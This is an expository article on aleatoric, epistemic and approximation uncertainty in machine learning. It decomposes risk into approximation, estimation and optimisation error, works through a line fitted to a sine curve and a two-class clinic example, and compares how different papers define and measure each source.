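# Epistemic, aleatoric and approximation uncertainty in machine learning

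## What separates a prediction from the truth?

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification is the study of how far a model's predictions are likely to be off, and why. The standard distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is randomness in the outcome itself. Even someone who knows everything about a fair coin cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, is ignorance that more information could remove. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give the example of guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss, but can find it in a dictionary.

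Approximation error does not fit well into the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Every model can represent only some functions, and the true relationship between inputs and outcomes may not be one of them. Approximation error is the difference between that relationship and the best function the model can represent. Work on deep learning often leaves it out, on the grounds that neural networks can approximate almost any function. Judging whether that is reasonable requires a precise account of how a prediction can differ from the truth.

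### Loss, risk and three functions

In supervised learning, a learner receives n training examples, each pairing an input x (say, a patient's test results) with an outcome y (the diagnosis), and returns a function that predicts y for new inputs. The usual theory assumes that all pairs, old and new, come independently from one fixed, unknown distribution. The lecture notes *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) describe this assumption as "never met in practice", and *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) counts a change of distribution between training and use as a separate source of uncertainty. The analysis below excludes such changes.

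A loss function measures how bad a prediction was. For quantities, the common choice is squared error, (y − prediction)², so an error of 2 has four times the loss of an error of 1. For predicted probabilities, it is log loss, −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model gives rain an 80% probability, the loss is 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. The loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero.

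The risk of a function h, written R(h), is its expected loss over the true distribution. Since that distribution is unknown, learners instead use the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the training examples. Three functions serve as reference points.

The Bayes predictor, f*, makes the best possible prediction at each input, given the true distribution of outcomes for that input. This prediction is the mean of y at x under squared error and the true probabilities under log loss. The predictor's risk is usually above zero because the same x can occur with different values of y.

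The best-in-class predictor, h*, is the function with the lowest risk among those the model can represent. These functions make up the hypothesis class, such as all straight lines or all the functions a given network can compute with some setting of its weights. When f* lies outside the class, statisticians call the model misspecified.

The trained predictor, ĥ, is what training on a finite dataset returns.

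Under log loss, the risk of f* is called entropy. The entropy of a distribution p, −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is the expected log loss of a forecaster who reports p exactly. It is 0.693 for a fair coin, 0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and zero for a certain outcome. A forecaster who gives heads 80% on a fair coin has an expected loss of 0.916, which is 0.223 more than the entropy. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the forecast is from the true probabilities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets out the general pattern: for any loss under which reporting the true distribution is the single best policy, risk equals a divergence from the truth plus an entropy. Squared error has the same structure: the divergence is the squared distance from the true mean, and the variance of the outcome takes the place of entropy.

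### Splitting the risk

One more function is needed for the bookkeeping. Let h_n be the member of the class that fits the n training examples best. Training aims at h_n but may stop short of it, so ĥ and h_n can differ. Adding and subtracting the risks of the functions in between gives

R(ĥ) = R(f*) + [R(h*) − R(f*)] + [R(h_n) − R(h*)] + [R(ĥ) − R(h_n)].

Everything on the right cancels except R(ĥ), so the equation holds for any loss and any model. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimisation error, and their sum is the excess risk. Some of these terms have other names elsewhere. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet added the optimisation term to the older split into approximation and estimation error. Approximation error cannot be negative, because no function beats f*, and neither can estimation error, because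 no function in the class beats h*. Optimisation error can be negative, as Alamri and colleagues point out, because a training run that stops early may land closer to h* than the best fit to the sample does.

The terms are separated because a different resource reduces each. Approximation error depends on the class and the true distribution but not on the number of examples n, so only a richer or better chosen class reduces it. More data reduces estimation error, and more computation reduces optimisation error by letting training get closer to h_n.

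A richer class can lower approximation error, but it usually raises estimation error because it leaves more for the data to determine. Bach shows this with polynomials fitted to 20 noisy observations of a quadratic curve. The error on fresh data is 0.16 for a constant and 0.07 for a quadratic, but it reaches 0.24 at degree 10 and 14,526 at degree 15. From degree 2 upwards the class contains the true curve, so approximation error is zero and all of that growth is estimation error. Meanwhile, the error on the 20 training points falls to 0.01.

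Alamri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a classification problem with known true probabilities and a curved boundary between two classes. As they added data, the predictions of a sufficiently large neural network converged on the true probabilities. Logistic regression stopped improving before it reached them, because it can only draw a straight boundary. With 20,000 examples, widening the network from one or two hidden units closed the gap between its predictions and the true probabilities. With 200 examples, a network of intermediate width came closest, and wider networks were further from them.

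When data is plentiful, computation becomes a constraint too. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples and large-scale if it is limited by computing time. In the large-scale case, a rough optimiser can learn better than a precise one because it gets through more examples in the time allowed. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one example at a time, is good at reducing the true risk even though it is poor at minimising the empirical risk. Their analysis holds the model class fixed and leaves out approximation error, since treating it properly would have meant dealing with the choice of models and features. This is reasonable for a paper about optimisers, but it does not show that approximation error is small.

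### A straight line fitted to a sine curve

In a small example, we can work out every term by hand. Let x be uniform on [−π, π] and let y = sin(x) plus noise with mean zero and variance 0.04. The model class consists of lines through the origin, h(x) = bx, whose only parameter is the slope b. The loss is squared error.

For squared error the split takes a convenient form, which Kakade, in *Introduction and the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, proves in a few lines. Write y − h(x) as (y − f*(x)) + (f*(x) − h(x)) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because y − f*(x) has mean zero at every x. What remains is

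R(h) = average noise variance + E[(f*(x) − h(x))²],

where E stands for the average over the distribution. Here f*(x) = sin(x), and the noise contributes 0.04 whatever line one picks.

*Approximation error.* The best slope minimises E[(sin x − bx)²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[x sin x] / E[x²]. On this interval E[x sin x] = 1 and E[x²] = π²/3, so the best slope is 3/π², about 0.304. The mean squared gap between that line and the curve is

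E[sin² x] − (3/π²) · E[x sin x] = 1/2 − 3/π² ≈ 0.196.

*Estimation error.* With n points, least squares returns a slope that varies from sample to sample. A slope that is off by d costs an extra d² · E[x²], so the estimation error is the variance of the slope times π²/3. The variance needs some care, because the textbook formula assumes that the truth is a line. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, give a large-sample version that holds without that assumption, and Gao and Ding (2026), in *Misspecified regressions with mixed regressors*, restate it. For one slope it reads

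variance of slope ≈ E[(m(x)² + 0.04) · x²] / (n · E[x²]²),

where m(x) = sin x − 3x/π² is the misfit at x. Expanding the square requires three averages: E[x² sin² x] = π²/6 − 1/4, E[x³ sin x] = π² − 6 and E[x⁴] = π⁴/5. They give E[m(x)² x²] ≈ 0.842. The noise adds 0.04 · π²/3 ≈ 0.132, for a total of 0.974. With n = 100 the estimation error is therefore about 0.974 / (100 · 3.29), or 0.003.

The *optimisation error* is zero here because least squares has an exact solution. If an iterative solver stopped early, at 0.25 when the best fit to the sample was 0.304, this error would be about 0.01. But if the best fit to the sample were 0.33, which is within the ordinary spread for 100 points, a solver that stopped at 0.31 would have a lower risk than one that finished.

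| Part of the risk | Value with 100 points | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of f* (noise) | 0.040 | nothing, as long as x is the only input |
| Approximation error | 0.196 | a richer class |
| Estimation error | 0.003 | more data |
| Optimisation error | 0 | more computation |
| Total | 0.239 | |

Approximation error makes up about four fifths of the total, as one would expect when fitting a line to a full wave. The estimation error is surprisingly large. For a linear model with d coefficients and fixed inputs, *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) gives the standard bound as noise variance × d/n, which here would be 0.0004. The actual figure is about seven times that because of the misfit. When a line cannot follow a curve, its slope depends on which parts of the curve the sample covers. Buja and colleagues show this with two noiseless samples of five points from the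 same curve, which produce different lines. The error terms add up to the total, but they are not independent, because a poorly fitting model class can also increase the estimation error.

The approximation error also depends on where the inputs fall. If x ranged over [−1, 1] instead, where a sine curve is nearly straight, the best slope would be about 0.90 and the approximation error about 0.0006, so the class of lines that is badly misspecified for the original inputs would be almost perfect for these.

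This breakdown overlaps with the bias–variance decomposition, but *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that the two do not match exactly. Bias is the distance from f* to the trained predictor averaged over many possible training sets. For linear fits, Kakade splits bias into the approximation error and an estimation bias, which is the distance from h* to that average. Regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's coefficients small, is a common cause of estimation bias. In the sine example, a penalty that shrank the slope by a tenth on average would add a bias term of about 0.003 without changing the class or its approximation error.

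### Why the source matters

Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that separating the sources of uncertainty is useful because a system often has options besides answering. It can decline and pass the case to a person, or it can ask for more information first. They are replying to a common Bayesian argument that the sources need not be separated, since only the amount of uncertainty may matter when a system has to answer. They borrow an example from weather forecasting. A forecaster may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on little data and be quite unsure of that figure. More observations would help only in the second case.

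*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) uses this distinction to decide when a predictor should abstain. Ordinary systems that can abstain do so whenever total uncertainty is high, but the proposed predictor abstains only when its regret on an input, the expected loss due to its lack of knowledge, exceeds a set threshold. It would predict the toss of a coin it had good evidence was fair, since no predictor could do better, but abstain on an input unlike anything in its training data. Active learning, in which the model chooses which examples people label, needs the same distinction because extra labels are largely wasted where the outcome is mostly chance.

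Haußmann and colleagues note that a single best guess is not enough in medicine or driving, and in these fields the choice of remedy for uncertainty can be expensive. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring additional features can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty, because outcomes that look random given one test result may be predictable given two. This means paying for new measurements on every case. A shortage of data instead calls for more cases with the old measurements, and a poor model class calls for neither.

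In the sine example, the total error is 0.239. An analyst who attributed all of it to noise would leave the model unchanged. One who attributed it to a shortage of data and collected 10,000 points instead of 100 would reduce it to 0.236. Adding an x³ term to the line, with the original 100 points, would reduce it to about 0.045.

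## How are the three sources defined, and do researchers agree?

Papers on uncertainty in deep learning usually name two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic, but *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz, 2018) adds a third, approximation uncertainty. Approximation uncertainty describes the errors of a model too simple to fit the data, such as a linear model fitted to a sine curve. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variance of the outcome given the input features. It comes from hidden variables or measurement errors, and collecting more data under the same conditions will not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty describes errors due to a lack of experience in some region of the input space, and new data from that region will reduce it.

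For the line fitted to a sine curve with 100 points, these definitions match the risk terms fairly well, with approximation uncertainty at 0.196, aleatoric at 0.040 and epistemic at about 0.003. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz leave approximation uncertainty out of their analysis because neural networks are universal approximators, and develop measures for the other two.

Those measures match the risk terms less closely than the definitions do. For aleatoric uncertainty, the researchers train a network to output every quantile of the outcome (the value that the outcome stays below with a given probability) and take the width of the interval between a low and a high quantile. For epistemic uncertainty, they train a set of simple functions, called certificates, to return zero when applied to the network's internal features for each training example. A value far from zero on a new input signals that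 the input is unlike the training data. The interval width is in the units of the outcome but the certificate score is not, so the two cannot simply be added. The researchers leave the problem of combining them to future work.

They also describe epistemic uncertainty as inversely proportional to the density of training examples, which is not the same as the error due to limited data. For example, every line through the origin predicts 0 at x = 0, so a model restricted to such lines has no estimation error there, even if the nearest training example is far away.

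*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on risk analysis in engineering, has been cited for the three-way count, but it sorts uncertainty into two categories ("aleatory" is the engineers' word for aleatoric). Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen write that there may be many sources of uncertainty, but they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. When a straight line fits the data poorly, a modeller can replace it with a curve, so the misfit is epistemic under this definition.

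Some authors set a third category apart, though they differ on what belongs in it. TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Uncertainty Classification* uses "error" for identifiable deficiencies in a model that do not come from a lack of knowledge. It notes that some people call this model error and some group it with epistemic uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) instead adds "ontological" uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the frame (the variables, categories and model class) is adequate. Epistemic uncertainty then covers only quantities inside that frame. Older names for much the same thing as ontological uncertainty include model-form or model-structure uncertainty in statistics, deep uncertainty in policy analysis and Knightian uncertainty in economics.

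The 0.196 in the sine example could go in either category, depending on what the analyst knows. If the analyst knows that the truth is a curve but fits a line anyway, perhaps for speed, it is an error in the textbook's sense. If the analyst has never suspected a curve, it is ontological uncertainty, though the loss is the same.

### One phrase for two gaps

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the same three functions, f*, h* and ĥ, but name the gaps between them differently. They call the gap from f* to h* model uncertainty, because it depends on the choice of model class, and the gap from h* to ĥ approximation uncertainty, because ĥ approximates h*. Both count as epistemic. So "approximation uncertainty" refers to the effect of limited data in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's paper, but to the limits of the model class in the other paper. In the sine example, the effect of limited data is 0.003 and the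 limits of the model class account for 0.196.

The term "model uncertainty" is also ambiguous. In a footnote, Hüllermeier and Waegeman warn that some people call a single function a model. Those people would take "model uncertainty" to mean doubt about which function in the class is right, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman call approximation uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues use the term as another name for epistemic uncertainty as a whole.

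The confusion arises partly because people use the same words for an error and for uncertainty about that error. The approximation error of a model class is a fixed number, whether or not anyone knows it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman connect model uncertainty with uncertainty about which class is correct. Quantifying that uncertainty would require comparing many candidate classes, which they do not think is feasible in practice. Learning methods therefore normally treat the chosen class as correct and represent uncertainty only about which of its functions to choose.

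The resulting uncertainty depends heavily on the hypothesis class. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with classifiers that label every point inside a rectangle positive and every point outside it negative. The training data are free of noise, so any rectangle that mislabels an example is ruled out. If the sides must be parallel to the axes, all the remaining rectangles give the same label to two of three new points. If the rectangles may also be tilted, there is no such agreement on any of the three. The narrower class gives more certainty from the same data, but the procedure doesn't check whether the true region is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes.

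It therefore matters whether an author uses "epistemic" narrowly, for uncertainty due to limited data alone, or broadly, to include approximation error as well. Some definitions mix the two senses. *JUCAL* describes epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about the true distribution of outcomes, and says this should shrink as training data accumulate. It can shrink to zero only if the model class contains the true distribution.

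DEUP (direct epistemic uncertainty prediction), a method by Lahlou and colleagues, applies the broad sense of epistemic uncertainty in full. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) describes it as equating epistemic uncertainty with the whole excess of the expected loss over the Bayes predictor's loss. A second model learns to predict this excess from errors on examples outside the training set. In the sine example the target would be 0.199, and DEUP would not separate the part due to the class from the part due to the data.

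### Five sources

Jiménez and colleagues make a finer division, into five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Two of them are the parts of bias: approximation error, and estimation bias, the gap from h* to the average trained predictor. That average now also runs over the random choices made during training. The other three are new:

- Data uncertainty is the variation in ĥ that comes from having drawn this training set and not another from the same distribution.
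- Procedural uncertainty is the variation in ĥ that comes from the training process itself, for example from random initial weights or the order of the examples.
- Distributional uncertainty comes from a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use.

They use "model uncertainty" to mean approximation error and estimation bias combined, which is yet another meaning of the phrase. They call the combination of data and procedural uncertainty "estimation uncertainty".

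Huang, Lam and Zhang introduced the distinction between data and procedural uncertainty and used it to split the variance of a network's predictions. Suppose that training on dataset A from two random starts gives the predictions 1 and 3 for some input, and that training on dataset B gives 5 and 7. The variance of all four predictions is 5. The variance within each dataset is 1, which is the procedural part. The averages for the two datasets are 2 and 6, and their variance of 4 is the data part. Alamri and colleagues show that the two parts also add up under log loss and similar losses, with a suitable divergence in place of the squared distance.

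This affects deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. They are a popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and users take the disagreement among the networks as the estimate. But someone who has only dataset A will see the predictions 1 and 3, which have a variance of 1, so the estimate leaves out the other 4.

Haußmann and colleagues split epistemic uncertainty along similar lines, into training variability, data variability, model bias and domain shift. They also apply the physicists' distinction between statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, and systematic uncertainty, which persists until someone corrects an assumption. Training and data variability are statistical, while model bias, their term for the gap between f* and h*, is systematic. They warn against equating "statistical" with "aleatoric". For example,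 the error bar on an estimated event rate is statistical but epistemic, because it shrinks with more counts, while the randomness of each event does not change.

The table translates between these vocabularies. It leaves out changes of distribution, which have no counterpart in the split of the risk.

| Source | Randomness of the outcome | Gap from f* to h* | Gap from h* to ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical learning theory | risk of f* | approximation error | estimation error and optimisation error |
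| Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz | aleatoric uncertainty | approximation uncertainty | epistemic uncertainty |
| Hüllermeier and Waegeman | aleatoric uncertainty | model uncertainty | approximation uncertainty |
| Lahlou and colleagues (DEUP) | loss of the Bayes predictor | epistemic uncertainty, undivided | epistemic uncertainty, undivided |
| Huang, Lam and Zhang (variance only) | outside the variance split | outside the variance split | data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty |
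| Jiménez and colleagues | aleatoric uncertainty | approximation error | estimation bias, data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty |
| Haußmann and colleagues | aleatoric uncertainty | model bias | data variability and training variability |

### Why bias is not approximation error

It is tempting to simplify the table by matching approximation error with bias and estimation error with variance. Alamri and colleagues say that the uncertainty literature often does this. Brown and Ali wrote a paper in 2024 to show that it is wrong, and Jiménez and colleagues took the notion of estimation bias from it. Under squared error, and averaging over training sets, the two divisions are related as follows:

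bias = approximation error + estimation bias

estimation error + optimisation error = estimation bias + variance.

The divisions agree on the total excess risk and disagree only about where the estimation bias belongs.

The bias–variance decomposition counts it as bias, and learning theory counts it among the estimation and optimisation errors.

Regularisation usually makes estimation bias positive, as the penalty that shrank the slope did in the sine example. Estimation bias can also be negative because, as Jiménez and colleagues point out, the average trained predictor need not belong to the model class. They give the example of decision stumps, which each make a single yes-or-no split. An average of several stumps can be a more complex tree.

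A small example shows the effect. Let the truth be y = x, with x uniform on [0, 1] and no noise, and let the class consist of functions with a single step. The best of these steps from 1/4 to 3/4 at x = 1/2, and its mean squared error, 1/48, is the approximation error. Now suppose that training on small samples puts the step at 1/3 half of the time and at 2/3 the other half, with the best level on each side. Each of these two functions has an error of 1/36. Their average has two steps, with levels 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and its error is 1/72, which is lower than that of any function in the class.

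In units of 1/144, the total error is 4. Learning theory divides it into an approximation error of 3 and an estimation error of 1, while the bias–variance decomposition divides it into a bias of 2 and a variance of 2. The estimation bias is the bias minus the approximation error, or 2 − 3 = −1.

So we cannot tell from a measured bias how much a richer class would help. Here the bias understates the approximation error, but for a heavily regularised network it could be large even though the class contains f*. Jiménez and colleagues worry more about the regularised network. They accept that approximation error vanishes for universal approximators, but argue that training on finite data always requires some regularisation, so estimation bias remains. Variance-based measures of epistemic uncertainty leave out both approximation error and estimation bias.

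### How new inputs redraw the boundary

All of these schemes treat the randomness of the outcome as given. But f* is the best prediction from a particular set of input features, so different features would give a different f*.

An extra feature can remove apparent randomness, as when a second test result makes a diagnosis predictable. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that extra features generally increase epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

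That does not hold in general, though it seems right for features that carry little information. Suppose y = x₁ + x₂ plus noise of variance 0.04, where x₂ is +1 or −1 at random. If a linear model has only x₁ as input, x₂ acts as noise and the noise variance is 1.04. With 100 examples, the standard formula (noise variance × number of coefficients / n) gives an estimation error of 0.0104. Adding x₂ as a second input reduces this to 0.04 × 2/100, or 0.0008. The error falls even though the model has twice as many coefficients to learn, because the noise variance is much lower.

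Adding an input can also turn noise into approximation error. Let y = x₁ · x₂, with x₁ uniform on [−1, 1] and x₂ again +1 or −1 at random. If x₁ is the only input, y is as likely to be x₁ as −x₁, so the best prediction is 0 everywhere. A linear model can make that prediction, so its risk of 1/3 is entirely aleatoric. If x₂ is added as an input, the two inputs together determine y exactly, and the aleatoric uncertainty is zero. But the best linear function is still 0 everywhere and its risk is still 1/3, all of which is now approximation error. A model with a product term would reduce the risk to zero.

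Earthquake engineers have long known that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. A National Academies review of earthquake-hazard analysis compares two ways of modelling the same site in the eastern United States. One treats earthquakes as random events with a uniform rate across a zone. The other represents individual faults, and its epistemic uncertainty is much greater because their number, location and orientation are uncertain. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which someone with full knowledge of the coin's physical state could predict better than chance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* concludes that the boundary is "a modeling decision about where to stop refining".

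Haußmann and colleagues accept this for dice but not for everything. In standard quantum mechanics, the moment an atom decays is random by physical law, and no richer model would make it predictable. "Aleatoric" therefore covers randomness whether or not anyone could, in principle, explain it. The decompositions treat both kinds alike, so the difference matters mainly to someone deciding whether to look for better inputs.

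### The case against two categories

Much of the recent argument is about a formula that Gal proposed in 2016. It applies to second-order methods, which give a distribution over predictive distributions instead of a single one. Bayesian networks and deep ensembles are examples. For such a method,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement.

People commonly read the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement between networks, or mutual information, as epistemic. If one network gives heads a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average prediction is 50%, which has a total entropy of 0.693. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the disagreement is the remaining 0.368. If both networks give heads a probability of 50%, the total is still 0.693 but the disagreement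 is zero.

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that under this reading each word refers to several different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data, the entropy of the training data, the entropy of the real outcomes used for evaluation, and the average entropy in Gal's formula. These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose the task is to predict the bias of a fair coin from n tosses. The entropy of the training data is 0.693 × n, which grows without limit as n increases, while the uncertainty about the bias can shrink to zero.

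The entropy left after unlimited data also differs from the entropy of the real outcomes if the model class does not contain the truth. With unlimited data, the squared error of the line fitted to the sine curve settles at 0.236, of which only 0.040 is noise. The other 0.196 is approximation error, but someone who defines "aleatoric" as whatever more data cannot remove will count it as aleatoric too.

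Bickford Smith and colleagues prefer to define reducible uncertainty as the drop in predictive entropy that unlimited further data would bring. They prove that Gal's disagreement term is an estimate of this drop, and that it is the best estimate under squared error if the model's probability distribution over its parameters is assumed to be correct. They report that in Bayesian deep learning, such estimates can differ severely from the drop that occurs when the data arrive.

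Even the actual drop in uncertainty can be negative, because data can make a model less certain. Suppose a forecaster always reports the observed frequency, and a fair coin lands heads on its first three tosses. The forecast is then 100% heads, with zero entropy. Further tosses will raise the entropy to 0.693, so the "reducible" uncertainty is −0.693, even though the forecasts are improving. Alamri and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a change in uncertainty means little unless we also know how the forecast's distance from the truth changed.

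They also think that asking whether uncertainty is reducible is incomplete without specifying the resource that would reduce it, whether data, a richer model class or computation. Gal's formula doesn't refer to any of these resources, so it cannot show on its own that its disagreement term is the reducible part.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that "more data" is too vague. In its constructed example, the outcome equals the result of a hidden fair coin toss. No amount of data from the distribution on which the model will operate reveals that result, but a single observation obtained in a different way does. Similarly, if a bathroom scale might read a kilogram too heavy, weighing more people on it will never reveal whether it does, but weighing one object of known weight will.

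This uncertainty does not fit well into the two-way split. Gal's formula classifies all 0.693 of it as disagreement, and therefore as epistemic. It is not epistemic under the rule that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with more training data, so it would have to be aleatoric, even though one observation can remove it. The paper proves that no classification can satisfy both the formula and the rule.

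In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Kirchhof and colleagues collect further conflicts and find that some published definitions directly contradict each other. They suggest that the causes of an uncertainty matter more than whether it is labelled aleatoric or epistemic, and that each task may need its own measure.

One such conflict arises when someone considers every possible bias of a coin equally plausible. One of the axioms proposed by Wimmer and colleagues treats this as complete ignorance, which should have the highest epistemic uncertainty. But Alamri and colleagues calculate that the disagreement term is only 0.19 in this case. It is 0.69 for someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails. That person could find out which with a single toss, whereas the first would need a great many to learn the bias. Which of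 them is more ignorant depends on whether ignorance means how many possibilities remain or how much they differ.

### The defence

Sale and colleagues defended the two-way split in 2026, arguing, in Alamri and colleagues' summary, that it always refers to a stated setup, which includes what is allowed to change (the amount of data, the features, the model class). The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics have found faults in particular formulas or in unstated assumptions, but not in the distinction itself.

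This seems to answer the hidden coin toss well. The uncertainty is epistemic if the setup allows the other kind of observation, and irreducible if it does not. It is a weaker answer to Bickford Smith and colleagues, whose complaint is largely about how people use the words. Labelling a figure "epistemic uncertainty" does not specify the setup, and neither do the usual formulas. Alamri and colleagues take a middle position, considering the terms meaningful once the learning scenario is precise but overloaded in the current literature.

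Whether approximation error counts as epistemic or irreducible depends largely on the setup. If an analyst is committed to straight lines, no amount of data will reduce the 0.196 in the sine example, so it is irreducible, like the noise. But if the analyst may add an x³ term, the same 0.196 is epistemic.

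## Where in the input space does each source matter?

The approximation error of 0.196 in the sine example is an average over the input range. The best line agrees with the curve at some inputs and is off by almost 1 at others. Someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction needs the figures for that input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case rather than on average.

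Aleatoric uncertainty is high where inputs that look the same lead to different outcomes, because two classes overlap or the measurements are noisy. The amount of noise often varies across the input space. For example, lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is less accurate for distant objects (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Epistemic uncertainty in the narrow sense tends to be high where training examples are sparse. Approximation error is high where the true function curves more sharply than the model can represent, which can happen even where training examples are dense.

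### The sine example, input by input

As before, x is uniform on [−π, π], the outcome is sin(x) plus noise of variance 0.04, and the model is a line through the origin, fitted to 100 points. The best slope is 3/π², or 0.304, so the squared misfit at an input x is

(sin x − 0.304x)².

At π/2 the curve is at 1 and the line is at 0.477, so the squared misfit is 0.523² = 0.273. At π the curve is at 0 and the line is at 0.955, so the squared misfit is 0.912. The line crosses the curve at about 2.35, so the misfit there is almost zero.

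The estimation variance at x measures how much the prediction there would vary if the analyst refitted the line on new samples of 100 points. The prediction is x times the slope, so its variance is x² times the variance of the slope. The large-sample formula from Buja and colleagues gives a slope variance of 0.974 / (100 · 3.29²), or about 0.0009. At x = 2π, the estimation variance is 0.0009 · 39.5, or about 0.036.

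| Input x | Noise variance | Squared misfit | Estimation variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| π/2 | 0.040 | 0.273 | 0.002 | 0.315 |
| 2.35 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| π | 0.040 | 0.912 | 0.009 | 0.961 |
| 2π (outside the data) | 0.040 | 3.648 | 0.036 | 3.72 |

Nearly all of the variation in the last column comes from misfit. At π/2, the misfit is more than 100 times the estimation variance, so refitting the line on new samples would give almost the same wrong prediction each time.

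The misfit at any one input depends on what the model has to fit elsewhere, so it can be large even where some function in the class is right. A line with slope 0.637 would meet the curve at π/2, and a flat line would meet it at π. No line in the class does both, so the best line is a compromise between them.

The row for 2π assumes that the sine curve and the noise continue beyond the training range. The line predicts about 1.91 there, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across samples. The true mean is 0, so the prediction is off by about ten standard deviations. With 10,000 training points, the standard deviation would fall to 0.019, but the prediction would still be about 1.91. The 0.196 excludes this error because it is an average over the training range only. Haußmann and colleagues would classify the error as domain shift, which they treat as uncertainty about where the model is valid.

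Valdenegro-Toro shows a more flexible model trained on a sine curve over the same interval. Like the line, it fails outside the interval, but its reported uncertainty rises there, so the user gets some warning. The line's variance also rises, by a factor of four between π and 2π, but that is far too little for the size of its error.

Most of the estimation variance at a given input comes from misfit, as it does on average over all inputs. Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, write a linear model's prediction as the best linear prediction plus separate terms for noise, misspecification and regularisation. In the sine example, noise contributes only 0.005 to the variance at 2π, and misfit contributes the remaining 0.031. An analyst who redrew the noise but kept the same 100 inputs would see only the 0.005. When Nodet and George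 trained neural networks on sin(x)/x with few examples near x = 0, redrawing only the labels likewise gave a much smaller variance in that region than redrawing the whole dataset.

### A two-class problem

The same map applies to classification. Suppose a clinic uses two blood measurements to separate ill patients from healthy ones. The true boundary is an arch with the ill patients underneath, but the model can only draw a straight line.

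The aleatoric region is the stretch of the boundary where ill and healthy patients have the same measurements. A prediction near 50% is correct there. Data from more patients of the same kind would not make it more certain, though a third measurement might.

The clinic has no patients in the corner where both measurements are very high. Lines fitted to different samples of patients cross this corner at different angles, so the predicted class there depends on which patients were sampled. More patients from the corner would reduce this uncertainty, and so would more patients from elsewhere if they narrowed the range of angles.

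Approximation error is concentrated under the top of the arch. The best line cuts across the arch, so some patients fall above the line but below the curve. The model classifies them as healthy, although nearly all are ill and the training data may contain thousands of them. If the model is a logistic regression, its confidence depends only on distance from the line, so it is least confident along the line and more confident towards the top of the arch, where it is wrong. Refitting on new patients barely moves the line. The model places the boundary correctly at the two points where the line crosses the arch, much as the straight line agrees with the sine curve at 2.35.

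*Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (Kheirandish, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a similar picture with three new points to classify. One lies away from the training data, one lies where the classes overlap, and one lies where two classifiers trained on the same data with different settings disagree. That disagreement shows that the choice of model matters. In the clinic example, however, the only models to compare are straight lines, and all of them would misclassify the patients under the arch.

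### Is epistemic uncertainty inversely proportional to density?

Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz make the common claim that epistemic uncertainty is inversely proportional to the density of training examples. *Uncertainty quantification and out-of-distribution detection using surjective normalizing flows* (2023) repeats it in nearly the same words, and Valdenegro-Toro calls the two "inversely related". *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) makes the weaker claim that inputs in dense regions have low epistemic uncertainty and vice versa.

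If a model divides the input range into bins of equal width and predicts the average training outcome in each bin, the variance of its predictions is inversely proportional to the density of the data, as long as the noise variance is the same everywhere. With a noise variance of 0.04, the prediction has a variance of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 in a bin with 50 examples and 0.04/5 = 0.008 in a bin with 5. If the noise variance in the bin with 50 examples were 0.4 instead, the prediction there would have a variance of 0.4/50 = 0.008, the same as in the bin with 5.

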